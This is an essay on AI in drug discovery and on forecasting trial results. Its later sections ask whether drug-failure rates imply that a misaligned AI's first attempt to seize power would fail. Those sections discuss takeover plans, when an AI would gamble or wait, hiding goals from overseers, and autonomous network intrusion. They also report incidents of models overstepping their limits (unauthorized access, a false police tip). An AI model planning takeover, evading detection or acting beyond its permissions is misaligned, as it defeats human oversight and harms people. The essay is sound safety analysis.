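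If a model picked a target in December 2026 and the resulting drug followed rentosertib's schedule, the first small-trial result would come in early 2032 and approval around the start of 2038. AI may also speed up the trials, but a trial that has to follow patients for a year will still take at least that long.

The delay makes the early record look worse than it may turn out to be. A drug can fail in phase I or II, but it counts as a success only after getting through phase III. Four failures and few successes are roughly what one would expect at first, even from a group of drugs that eventually did better than average.

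Stronger models would not necessarily have avoided these failures, because nobody had measured whether the mechanisms of BEN-2293 and REC-994 mattered in patients. A 2026 model would have lacked that data too. It would probably have designed the molecules faster, and it might have given either drug a lower chance of success, since there was little evidence for both.

### Antibodies designed by computer

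Newer systems have produced evidence much more quickly in the laboratory. Many modern medicines are antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a particular target. Companies traditionally found them by immunizing animals or by screening enormous collections for a few that attached to the target. A designer now gives a program the target's shape and the spot where the antibody should attach, and the program proposes new antibodies to fit. Santoro reports that Absci, an American company, can get a working antibody after testing fewer than a hundred designs.

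In 2025 another American company, Chai Discovery, reported even better results from its program Chai-2. The company tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets in a single round of laboratory work. About 16% of the designs attached to their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for typical earlier programs. For half of the targets, at least one design attached.

If every design had an independent 16% chance, 20 designs would almost always include a success:

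1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

The real figure was 50%, so the program must have been good at some targets and poor at others. Making more designs for a difficult target would therefore help less than the average suggests.

This is still a large improvement in first attempts, and it came from better software. But it came in the part of biology where prediction is easiest. Like AlphaFold, the programs could learn from protein structures that scientists had already measured, and a laboratory can check their designs within weeks.

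Besides attaching to its target, an antibody drug must last long enough in the body, avoid provoking the patient's immune system, and act on a protein that matters to the disease. Chai's tests covered almost none of these other requirements.

The most advanced antibody in which AI played a large part is GB-0895, from the American company Generate Biomedicines. It targets TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. TSLP was already a proven target, since the FDA had approved another antibody against it in 2021. The company used AI to make GB-0895 attach more tightly to TSLP and last longer in the body, so that people with severe asthma might need an injection only every six months. AIAIAI.FYI lists two phase III trials of GB-0895, each with 786 planned participants, with main results expected between late 2028 and early 2029.

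## Can people or machines predict the result before the experiment?

Predicting a trial's result before it is known is the most direct test of how far reasoning can go. Forecasters have only the existing evidence about the drug, the target and the disease, so any skill must come from using that evidence well. So far, experts and AI systems mostly do better than chance, but not by much.

A low score doesn't prove that the result was impossible to predict from the evidence, because the forecasters may have used that evidence badly.

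A score also means little until it is compared with the score from always making the same prediction. *DeepImagine* (2026), a paper on forecasting trials with language models, reports that 50.45% of 14,451 recent phase II and III drug trials missed their main objectives. Always predicting failure would therefore be right about half the time. In narrower groups of trials, the split can be much more uneven, and always predicting the more common result can then look like skill.

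### Doctors' forecasts

Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies the ethics of medical research at McGill University, and colleagues have worked on several studies in which doctors forecast trial results. These studies often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the trial succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

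In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, 137 cancer specialists each forecast five trials in their own field. Their average score was 0.29 (lower is better), which is worse than always saying 50%. Their average forecast of 34% was fairly close to the 40% of trials that succeeded, but they were poor at telling which ones would succeed. A specialist who had said 34% for every trial would have scored about 0.24, so their opinions about particular trials made their forecasts worse.

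*The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from another group, 148 experts on breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. These experts did better, with Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.22 (lower is more accurate). Always saying 50% would score 0.25, but that is easy to beat when most trials fail. If 30% of trials succeed, always saying 30% scores 0.21.

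The better evidence of skill is the experts' AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a randomly chosen successful trial a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. A forecaster who gives every trial the same probability scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The experts scored 0.70 to 0.73, so they could tell successful trials from failed ones to some extent. Half of them received feedback on practice forecasts, which made no clear difference.

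Experts on neurology were less impressive. In an earlier study, only 18% of them did better than a noncommittal forecast.

The scientists running a trial probably know more about the drug than anyone else. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked such scientists how likely their own trials were to succeed, recruit enough patients and finish on time (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*). The scientists were too optimistic about both the science and the practicalities. A planner with the same knowledge and no stake in the result could have corrected for some of that optimism.

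None of these studies measures how well people can predict at their best. Doctors answering a survey have much less reason to spend days studying each trial than a company deciding whether to pay for a phase III trial.

### Predicting whether a trial will finish

Computer forecasts of trials predate language models. *A Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trial Risk Assessment* (Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues, 2025) covers 142 studies published between 2013 and 2024, some with AUCs as high as 0.96. Few of them forecast trials that were still running.

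Many of these programs also predict something other than whether a drug works. Teodoro and colleagues explain that those that predict "phase success" mostly predict whether a trial will run to its planned end. A trial can finish as planned and still show that the drug is useless.

Even specialists confuse predicting a trial's success with predicting its completion. HINT, a well-known predictor from 2022, combined data on the molecule, the disease and the rules for who could join the trial. *A Latent Risk–Aware Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Operational Success* (Halimi, Piffo and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT as predicting whether a trial met its primary endpoint, but *CTP-LLM* (Reinisch, He and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the programs that predict whether a trial was completed.

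Reinisch and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, further on about 6,000 trial descriptions to predict whether a drug would move on to the next phase. It was right 67% of the time overall and 75% of the time for phase III. They cite estimates that 60–70% of phase II trials and 30–40% of phase III trials fail. Always guessing failure in phase II and success in phase III would therefore be right 60–70% of the time, so the model added little. GPT-3.5's original training data could also have included some of the results.

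Predictions about how smoothly a trial will run get much higher scores. Halimi and colleagues, several of whom work for the Canadian company Sorintellis, used 13,700 trials to predict whether a trial would keep to its schedule, recruitment target and plan. Their F1 scores were 0.91 to 0.93. The F1 score combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. It can be high just because success is common. If 85% of trials succeed, always predicting success scores 0.92. Even a perfect forecast of how smoothly a trial will run would not show whether the drug works.

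### How the answers leak

A forecasting test is invalid if the question gives away the answer or the model has memorized it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) looked for both problems in forecasts of whether 675 phase III cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% of them did. In the larger set these trials came from, only 16% of those that ended early were recorded as stopping for lack of benefit, while 28% had trouble recruiting patients.

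One leak came from ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register of trials. When a trial ends, its organizers replace the planned number of patients with the actual number. If a trial was planned for 300 people and stopped after 96, its entry now lists 96, and a program that reads the entry can use that number as a sign that something went wrong. Ranking the trials by actual enrollment divided by planned enrollment gave an AUC of 0.755, while the planned number alone had no predictive value.

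Memorization was a bigger problem. Fezzi gave four language models the design of each trial without its title, registration number or enrollment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 69% of the trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 63%. Nobody can guess such a number from a trial's design, so these trials must have been in the models' training data. Given only the number and title, the models forecast the outcome about as well as they did from the full design.

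Fezzi then tried 136 trials that the register first listed as finished or stopped after December 1, 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. The models' AUCs fell sharply:

| Model | 675 earlier trials | 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Predicting that every later trial would finish would have been right 74% of the time, but would have given an AUC of 0.5. Claude's and GPT-5.5's predictions therefore contained some information about which trials were at risk. The other two models' predictions may have been no better than chance.

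Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it could have included some of the later outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 almost vanished on the 93 trials whose outcomes could have been in only Claude's training data, and was large on the 43 whose outcomes could have been in neither model's. Memorized outcomes would have produced the opposite pattern. Only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, though, so some of the large lead may be luck. The later trials may also have been harder to forecast, in which case the lack of memorized outcomes explains only part of the fall.

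### Predicting whether the drug works

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) set up a fairer test of whether AI can forecast a drug's effects. The team collected randomized drug trials whose results first became public after a cutoff date. Results often appear elsewhere long before they reach the official register, so the team searched press releases, financial statements, conference reports and blogs. They then checked 50 of the trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and found only one possible leak, a blurry LinkedIn photograph of a conference poster.

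Their later set has 857 questions about 240 trials, with a cutoff of August 31, 2025. Most ask whether patients on the drug would do significantly better than the comparison group on some measure ("superiority"). Others ask whether the trial would meet a stated endpoint. The team scored forecasts by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "yes" cases and the share of "no" cases that the forecaster gets right. A forecaster who always gives the more common answer therefore scores only 50%.

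| Forecaster | Superiority | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% |
| Random forest | 62% | 66% |
| Small neural network | 68% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 58% |

The random forest and the small neural network are ordinary statistical programs that the team trained on about 6,600 older trials. The language models did better than these programs on superiority questions but worse on endpoint questions. The endpoint scores are unstable. On an earlier set of trials, GPT-5 got 78% of endpoint questions right, 19 points more than on this set, although both sets came after its training data. The earlier set had only about 80 endpoint questions and the later one 145.

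A superiority score of 74% is useful but far from decisive. If the model identifies successes and failures equally well, a favorable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.8, which would raise a 10% chance of success to about 24%. Genetic support for a target is about equally strong evidence. A company can't just multiply the two likelihood ratios, because the model's forecast may already reflect the genetic evidence.

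Wang and colleagues gave each model about 15 similar completed trials with their results, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less than half a point on superiority. In preliminary tests, adding animal experiments and observational studies consistently made the models' forecasts worse. This is consistent with the criticism that animal tests poorly predict what happens in patients, but the models may also have used good evidence badly.

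Some of the errors were plainly failures of reasoning. One small model based its forecast for a trial called MIRACLE on a similar trial, MARVEL, and did not account for MIRACLE enrolling the kind of patients MARVEL had excluded, which a careful person would catch. *DeepImagine* describes a way to train models to predict one trial's result from another's. The model starts from the result of a related trial and learns to predict how it would change with a different treatment, number of patients or outcome measure. Models trained this way did substantially better than models trained to predict the result directly.

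AI companies have also begun to record forecasts before trial results come out. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave the news agency Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. Five of six were correct. One concerned del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy that Novartis's chief executive expected to earn $5 billion a year at its peak. BioinvestGPT had simulated the trial with virtual patients and predicted an insignificant benefit. The trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value, so investors had evidently expected a better result.

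That was a good prediction. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six predictions right about one time in nine, so the company will need many more forecasts to show that its method works.

### Does the model use what it knows about the drug?

A program can forecast trial results fairly well without knowing anything about the drug. For example, drugs tend to look better against a placebo than against another drug, and some outcomes are easier to improve than others. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) hid the drug from the simulator to measure how much that information contributes to the forecast.

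The test used 878 comparisons between a treatment and a control group, from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. The forecaster had to predict how much the share of patients who reached the main outcome would differ between the two groups. Koyun ran each model twice, once with the full description of the trial and once without anything that named or described the treatments.

The skill score is the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always predicting the average difference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.462 with the drug hidden and 0.570 with the drug shown. Most of its apparent skill therefore didn't depend on being told the drug. Seeing the drug removed about a fifth of the error that was left:

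1 − (1 − 0.570) ÷ (1 − 0.462) ≈ 0.20

For two weaker language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. Koyun also trained an ordinary machine-learning program on thousands of older trials from the register. Its predictions were worse when its input included the drug than when the drug was left out.

Sonnet 5 seemed to use the information about the drug sensibly. When Koyun swapped the treatment and control groups in the description, the model's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Its forecasts were worse when Koyun replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy pill loratadine in a heart trial, than when no drug was named.

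The figure of 0.20 may be too low because the hidden drug can be partly inferred from the rest of the description. For instance, a trial in patients with bowel inflammation who have never taken an antibody drug is probably testing an antibody or something similar. Haiku 4.5 correctly guessed the hidden drug's class 45% of the time. The figure could also be too high, since some of the results may have been in Sonnet 5's training data. Koyun could test for memory only with Llama, whose training data ended in December 2023. On 217 comparisons whose results came out later, the drug's name removed about 1% of Llama's error, but the plausible range of −10% to 12% is too wide to settle the question.

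Every trial has a limited number of patients, so its result differs a little from the drug's true effect. Koyun estimates that this chance error accounts for only about 9% of the variation between results. A forecaster who knew every drug's true effect would therefore score about 0.91, far above Sonnet 5's 0.57. But the existing evidence may not reveal those true effects, so the best score a forecaster could achieve with it is below 0.91 by an unknown amount.

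Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. The ranges it gave with 90% confidence contained the result 70% of the time. Still, it was more accurate when it was more confident. On the quarter of comparisons where it gave the narrowest ranges, its average error was 4 percentage points, compared with 10 overall. That could help a planner who is free to choose only the predictable cases. Some of those cases may be easy to predict for unhelpful reasons, such as everyone expecting the drug to make little difference.

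### Predicting what a cell will do

Trial forecasts leave out the biology. A more ambitious approach is to build a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a real cell responds to a change. Anna Greka, a physician and cell biologist, calls predicting this response the "cell perturbation prediction problem" in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (2026).

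A perturbation is any deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Scientists see its effect by measuring the cell's messenger RNA, which shows how active each gene is. Switching off one gene can make some genes more active and others less. The model learns from many such experiments, then must predict the changes in gene activity for a perturbation it hasn't seen, or for a familiar one in a new type of cell.

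A good model would help researchers choose drug targets. Greka imagines asking it which of several proteins to aim at, whether to turn that protein up or down, and whether doing so would harm other organs. Greka's team spent more than five years in the laboratory before finding the right target for one inherited kidney disease. The team then used AlphaFold to find a candidate drug unusually quickly.

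In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting how changing one or two genes affects the activity of others. For pairs of genes, the simple method was to add up the effects of changing each gene separately. If changing gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and changing gene B doesn't affect it, the method predicts that changing both will double it. This method can't capture interactions between A and B, which a deep model should be able to learn, but none of the seven models predicted the effects more accurately. Nor did they consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of past experiments, at predicting the effect of changing a single gene when their training data didn't include that change.

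Critics of this result blamed the scoring. Most genes barely respond to most perturbations, so a method that always predicts the average response can score well while revealing nothing about the particular gene. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that deep models beat such methods when the score gives more weight to the genes that change. The objection is reasonable, and the models may have learned more than the first comparison suggested. But a model meant to choose drug targets needs to do much more than beat a method that gives the same answer every time.

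The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, ran a public contest in 2025 called the Virtual Cell Challenge. Its data came from about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, and scientists had turned down one of 300 genes in each. Contestants saw the results for some of the genes and predicted the rest. Scoring was a problem here too, because contestants found they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that had little to do with biology. The organizers added a prize for models that did well on a wider range of measures.

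Even an excellent score in this contest would have covered one type of cell. Deep Phenotype, insitro's newsletter, estimates how much remains unmeasured. People have about 19,400 genes that code for proteins, and one large survey distinguished 475 types of human cell. Switching off each gene in each type would take:

19,400 × 475 ≈ 9 million experiments

That is about 10⁷. Deep Phenotype compares this with the roughly 10⁴ different perturbations that scientists have tried, in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell, nearly all of which have been grown in laboratories for years. It concludes that the data fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

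This comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares combinations of gene and cell type with perturbations alone. The largest gene-silencing dataset that Deep Phenotype lists, released in 2026 by the American company Xaira Therapeutics, covers the genome in sixteen kinds of cell. If it includes nearly every gene in all sixteen, it alone holds about 300,000 combinations, and the shortfall is closer to thirtyfold, which a few years of larger experiments could close.

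Experiments cannot close the rest of the gap. Switching off genes two at a time brings the number of possible experiments to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹, and each disease, dose and length of treatment adds more. Nobody will ever measure all of these, so scientists need models that can predict most of the results from a small sample. Scientists don't yet know whether cells are regular enough for that. Even if they are, a drug that makes diseased cells look healthy can still fail in patients, as Recursion's REC-994 did in a trial.

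### Better models or better data?

If reasoning is the main limit on forecasting, more capable models should forecast better from the same evidence. Existing studies provide only suggestive evidence on this, because larger models have usually also been trained on more text.

In Koyun's test, Sonnet 5 made more use of the drug's name than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. The difference may come from greater capability, more knowledge of pharmacology, or more memorized results. Koyun favors knowledge of pharmacology, since the register records which drugs people tested but not what the drugs do in the body. The program trained only on the register gained nothing from the drug's identity, even though it had plenty of trials to learn from.

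Results on the superiority questions in *CT Open* suggest that more capable models predict better, up to a point. Two small open models got 59–60% right, o3-mini got 72%, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 74%. GPT-5 beat o3-mini by only two points, though it is much more capable at most things. But all of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger.

The cleanest comparison of model size uses two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on much the same text. One has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the other has 70 billion. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) describes a test in which they ranked possible new drug targets for a disease. For targets that came up after training ended, the small version had an AUC of 0.727 and the large one 0.741, so making the model almost nine times as large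 improved the ranking very little. Scores before and after the end of training were nearly the same, so memory contributed little to them. However, the task was to predict which targets would enter trials, and companies often test targets that turn out to be wrong.

For virtual cells, the evidence favors data from perturbation experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on other perturbation experiments clearly improved predictions, even in a simple linear model, while training on large collections of undisturbed cells barely helped.

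## Do failed drugs show that a misaligned AI's first plan would fail?

Neither experts nor AI systems can yet predict reliably whether a drug will help patients. If a planner can't foresee how a body will respond, perhaps a misaligned AI couldn't foresee how the world would respond to an attempt to seize power. The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing power would be a new kind of operation in a very complex system, human society.
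2. Operations like that usually fail at first because the planner doesn't know enough about the system.
3. Intelligence can't supply the missing knowledge without trial and error.
4. People would notice a failed attempt and prevent further ones.

If all four are true, people would probably get a survivable warning. Drug trials are good evidence about why first attempts fail and how much intelligence helps, but much weaker evidence about whether seizing power resembles curing a disease or whether anyone would notice a failed attempt.

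### Why a first plan might fail

titotal, the physicist who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, developed a version of this argument in a follow-up essay. It concerns an AI that already knows the laws of physics, for example from reading Wikipedia, and asks whether the AI could use them to make a complicated plan work without experiments.

titotal's own field tries to calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. One equation governs them all, but nobody can solve it exactly for most materials because every electron affects every other. A simple model of a salt crystal has 28 electrons. If each electron can be at any of 10 points along each of three dimensions, it has 1,000 possible positions, so a full description of the crystal needs this many numbers:

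1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

That is about ten thousand times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so physicists use approximations. In titotal's example, a supercomputer needs 1 minute to analyze 100 electrons with a fast method and 100 minutes with a more accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the fast method takes about 2 years and the accurate one 19,000 years. Even the accurate method gets one basic electrical property of diamond wrong by 8%.

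A more intelligent AI might find better approximations. titotal replies that no law guarantees that a fast and accurate method exists. That is true, but AI systems have recently solved many mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it would be rash to assume that today's methods are close to the best possible.

Better mathematics can't reveal facts that the AI has no evidence about. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess that person's password on the first try. The AI learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, but a stranger named the cat before the family got it. The AI could improve its odds by guessing a common name, but nothing in the chat would indicate which name the stranger chose.

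titotal then examines the plan in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in which an AI gets people to help it build a molecular factory. titotal divides the plan into five steps and asks whether an AI could complete each one within a few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal thinks the chance that at least one step would fail this test is above 99%. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the chances multiply, as they do for the phases of drug trials. Five independent steps that each had a 40% chance of working would all work only about 1% of the time.

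An AI could run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge, but titotal replies that experiments take time, some mistakes can't be undone, and every experiment gives people a chance to discover the plan. The 99% estimate applies only to one speculative plan, which titotal doubts a real AI would choose. titotal doesn't conclude that every way of taking over would fail.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical for somewhat different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They think people should worry less about an AI's intelligence than about its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated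 knowledge and tools.

New knowledge often requires experiments on people or organizations, and drug testing is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Societies limit such experiments because they can do harm. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a car can kill someone while it is learning. A misaligned AI might not care about such harm, so ethical rules alone wouldn't slow it down. It would still have to wait for results and keep its experiments secret.

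Narayanan and Kapoor also think that chance limits how well anyone can predict some events. They call the part that nobody can predict "irreducible error", and expect AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people do. If they are right, an AI planning to seize power would be nearly as uncertain about the public's reaction as human plotters are.

They are optimistic mainly because they think a badly behaved AI would never get the chance to carry out a plan. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

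*ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair because what people learn about weak systems during a slow start may not apply to much stronger ones.

### Why a first plan might succeed

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power if it had a reasonably good connection to the outside world. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, extended the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare facing such an AI to playing chess against a program far better than any human. You can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the program's moves, since predicting them would require playing as well as it does.

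On this view, finding the flaw in one plan is little reassurance, because a better planner would have seen the flaw and chosen another plan. This is a good reply to titotal's 99% figure. Anyone who wants to show that people are safe has to consider the plans most likely to work, including ones nobody has thought of.

But the chess comparison assumes much of what the two sides disagree about. Success at chess, like AlphaZero's success at Go, depends on knowing all the rules and being able to practice. A planner in the real world would know only some of the rules and see only part of the situation, as Pfizer did when it tried to prevent heart disease by raising HDL.

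Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quietly gathers resources for a long time before people realize there is anything to stop, rather than relying on a single action. A drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trials, whereas Sable could change any part of its plan as it learned more. The idea of a single first attempt therefore fits such a plan poorly.

### Is seizing power harder than curing a disease?

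A drug can fail in more ways than a plan to seize power. To win approval, it has to help patients without doing them too much harm, and a company has to expect it to make money. About four in ten of the late-stage failures that Hwang and colleagues studied were for safety or business reasons. An AI seeking power wouldn't need a profitable product, and it might not care whom it harmed.

Many failed drugs, including torcetrapib, do what their designers intended inside the body but don't help patients. Disrupting a complex system is usually easier than improving it, because the system can go wrong in many more ways than it can get better. The success rate of treatments therefore underestimates how often attempts at disruption would work.

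Seizing power takes more than disruption, though. titotal points out that people can survive without computers or electricity, but an AI can't. The AI would need to keep power stations, data centers and repair crews working until it could replace them, while preventing people from using them against it. This is more like killing a tumor without killing the patient, which cancer drugs usually fail to do.

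People would also fight back. Governments and companies can work out what an attacker is doing, warn each other, and disconnect or shut down their machines, so a method that worked at first might stop working. Tumors and microbes can evolve resistance to a drug, but a patient's body doesn't study the drug and plan against it. In this respect the drug record understates how hard it would be to seize power, but only once someone has noticed the attack.

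Some of these differences make the AI's task easier than a drug developer's, others make it harder, and nobody knows how to weigh them. That makes 6.7% useless as an estimate of an AI's chance of success.

### Choosing a plan that can be rehearsed

Drug developers can't easily avoid hard problems, because patients need treatments for the diseases they have. An AI seeking power could choose among many methods, and it would have good reason to pick the ones it understood best. Medicines that worked at the first attempt were mostly those for which researchers knew the cause of the disease and had an early sign of whether the treatment was working. Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts of drug trials were also much more accurate when it was most confident. A planner that can choose its own problems should therefore fail less often than the average drug developer.

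Software is an obvious choice for a misaligned AI's first plan. People wrote it, so they already know most of its rules, and an exact copy behaves much like the original. The AI could rehearse its plan repeatedly on a copy, but drug developers can't rehearse a trial this way because they can't copy a patient.

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published evidence relevant to this question. It had tested whether AI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, although the network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12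 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network, where a more capable model succeeded every time. In this field, at least, greater ability does make first attempts succeed. Drug development has never offered such a clean comparison of more and less capable attempts at the same problem.

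The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All 12 runs used the same network. If the model's true success rate on that network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, but we can't infer from this how it would do on other networks.

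The models also relied on trial and error. AISI told Constantin's readers that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools as they went, and it mentioned no flawless plan made in advance. This supports the view that even a very capable planner has to learn by trying. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to success was 15.4 hours, whereas a drug company's learning takes ten years, and an outsider would have counted all of the model's work as one attempt. No defenders were present, so the test couldn't show whether they would have noticed the experiments in time.

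Seizing power would also take much more than breaking into a network. A complete plan would depend on how employees, voters, soldiers and governments reacted, and nobody can rehearse on an exact copy of them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what organizations know is never written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. A plan that failed for lack of knowledge would probably fail where it depended on people.

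### Ten attempts at 6.7%

A planner that usually fails can still expect to succeed eventually if it can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has the same 6.7% chance of success as Citeline's average drug candidate, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

The ten attempts could come from one AI over several years, or from ten systems at different companies.

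Ten attempts by copies of one AI model probably wouldn't be independent, because the copies would share the same knowledge and blind spots. The four CETP blockers similarly all relied on the same mistaken belief about HDL. If all ten attempts depended on the same false belief, making ten would be no better than making one.

However, an AI that survived a failed attempt could learn from it and fix the mistake, as Sanofi and GSK did with the dose of their COVID-19 vaccine, so its later attempts might be much more likely to succeed than its first.

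The result depends even more on whether a failure brings a response. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop all later ones. The chance that an attempt fails and another one follows is then q = (1 − p)(1 − d), and the chance of success within ten attempts is:

p × (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹)

With p at 6.7%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure stops all later attempts | Chance that one of ten attempts succeeds |
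|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 6.7% |

People would therefore benefit a great deal from noticing even half of the failures. The table assumes that the chance of success never improves, so it is too optimistic if the AI learns between attempts.

The argument also assumes that the AI keeps trying despite poor odds. Drug companies do this because a failed trial costs money but usually leaves them free to test another drug. An AI that expected people to shut it down after a failure would have a reason to wait. Suppose it values success at 1, being shut down at 0 and continuing to obey people at 0.3. It should try only if its chance of success is above 30%. With a 6.7% chance, it would not try, so people would get no warning.

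Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may soon replace it with a model that has different goals. An AI in that position has little to lose and might gamble on a poor plan. It might also overestimate its chances. Sonnet 5 was overconfident in its forecasts of drug trials, and the scientists who run the trials are overconfident too. The early failure that skeptics hope for is therefore most likely to come from an AI that is overconfident or running out of time.

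### Would anyone notice?

People design drug trials to reveal failure, with a goal stated in advance and a comparison group. A misaligned AI would not announce its plan to seize power, so if one step failed, people might see only a rejected form, a strange payment or a crashed program.

A small incident in 2026 shows how long an AI's actions can go unnoticed. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police didn't know until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked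 as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

The tip was a mistake made during a test and had nothing to do with seizing power. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the tip shows that a defense can work without anyone learning what it stopped. The spam filter kept the tip from detectives, and nobody at the police department realized that an AI had sent it. An attacker blocked by the same filter could try something else.

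Anthropic also took months to find a more serious incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 records of its models' work but missed the relevant ones, which it found only in August. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so it had no obvious reason to hide its actions. A model that wanted to hide them might have been harder to catch.

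This case also offers some hope, because the records existed and Anthropic could go back and search them. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which is more than any human staff could have read. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine the inside of a system as well as its behavior. A large operation would involve money, equipment and many people, so it would leave far more evidence than one web form. An attempt that came close to succeeding would therefore be much harder to miss than a small failure, which may well go unseen.

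Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee a sensible response. After torcetrapib failed publicly, three other companies went on testing CETP blockers, because they could reasonably blame the molecule instead of the idea that raising HDL prevents heart disease.

People who discovered a failed AI plan could make the same kind of mistake. They might blame a fault in one model's training, correct it and continue as before. Training the next model until it stopped misbehaving might fix its goals, or might only teach it to hide them, and they couldn't tell which by testing only its behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI's misbehavior to lead to a redesign, but a redesign makes people safer only if it removes the cause of the misbehavior.

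### People face a first attempt too

The argument from drug failure also applies to the people who build AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people might manage to make a powerful AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks the first serious failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to try again.

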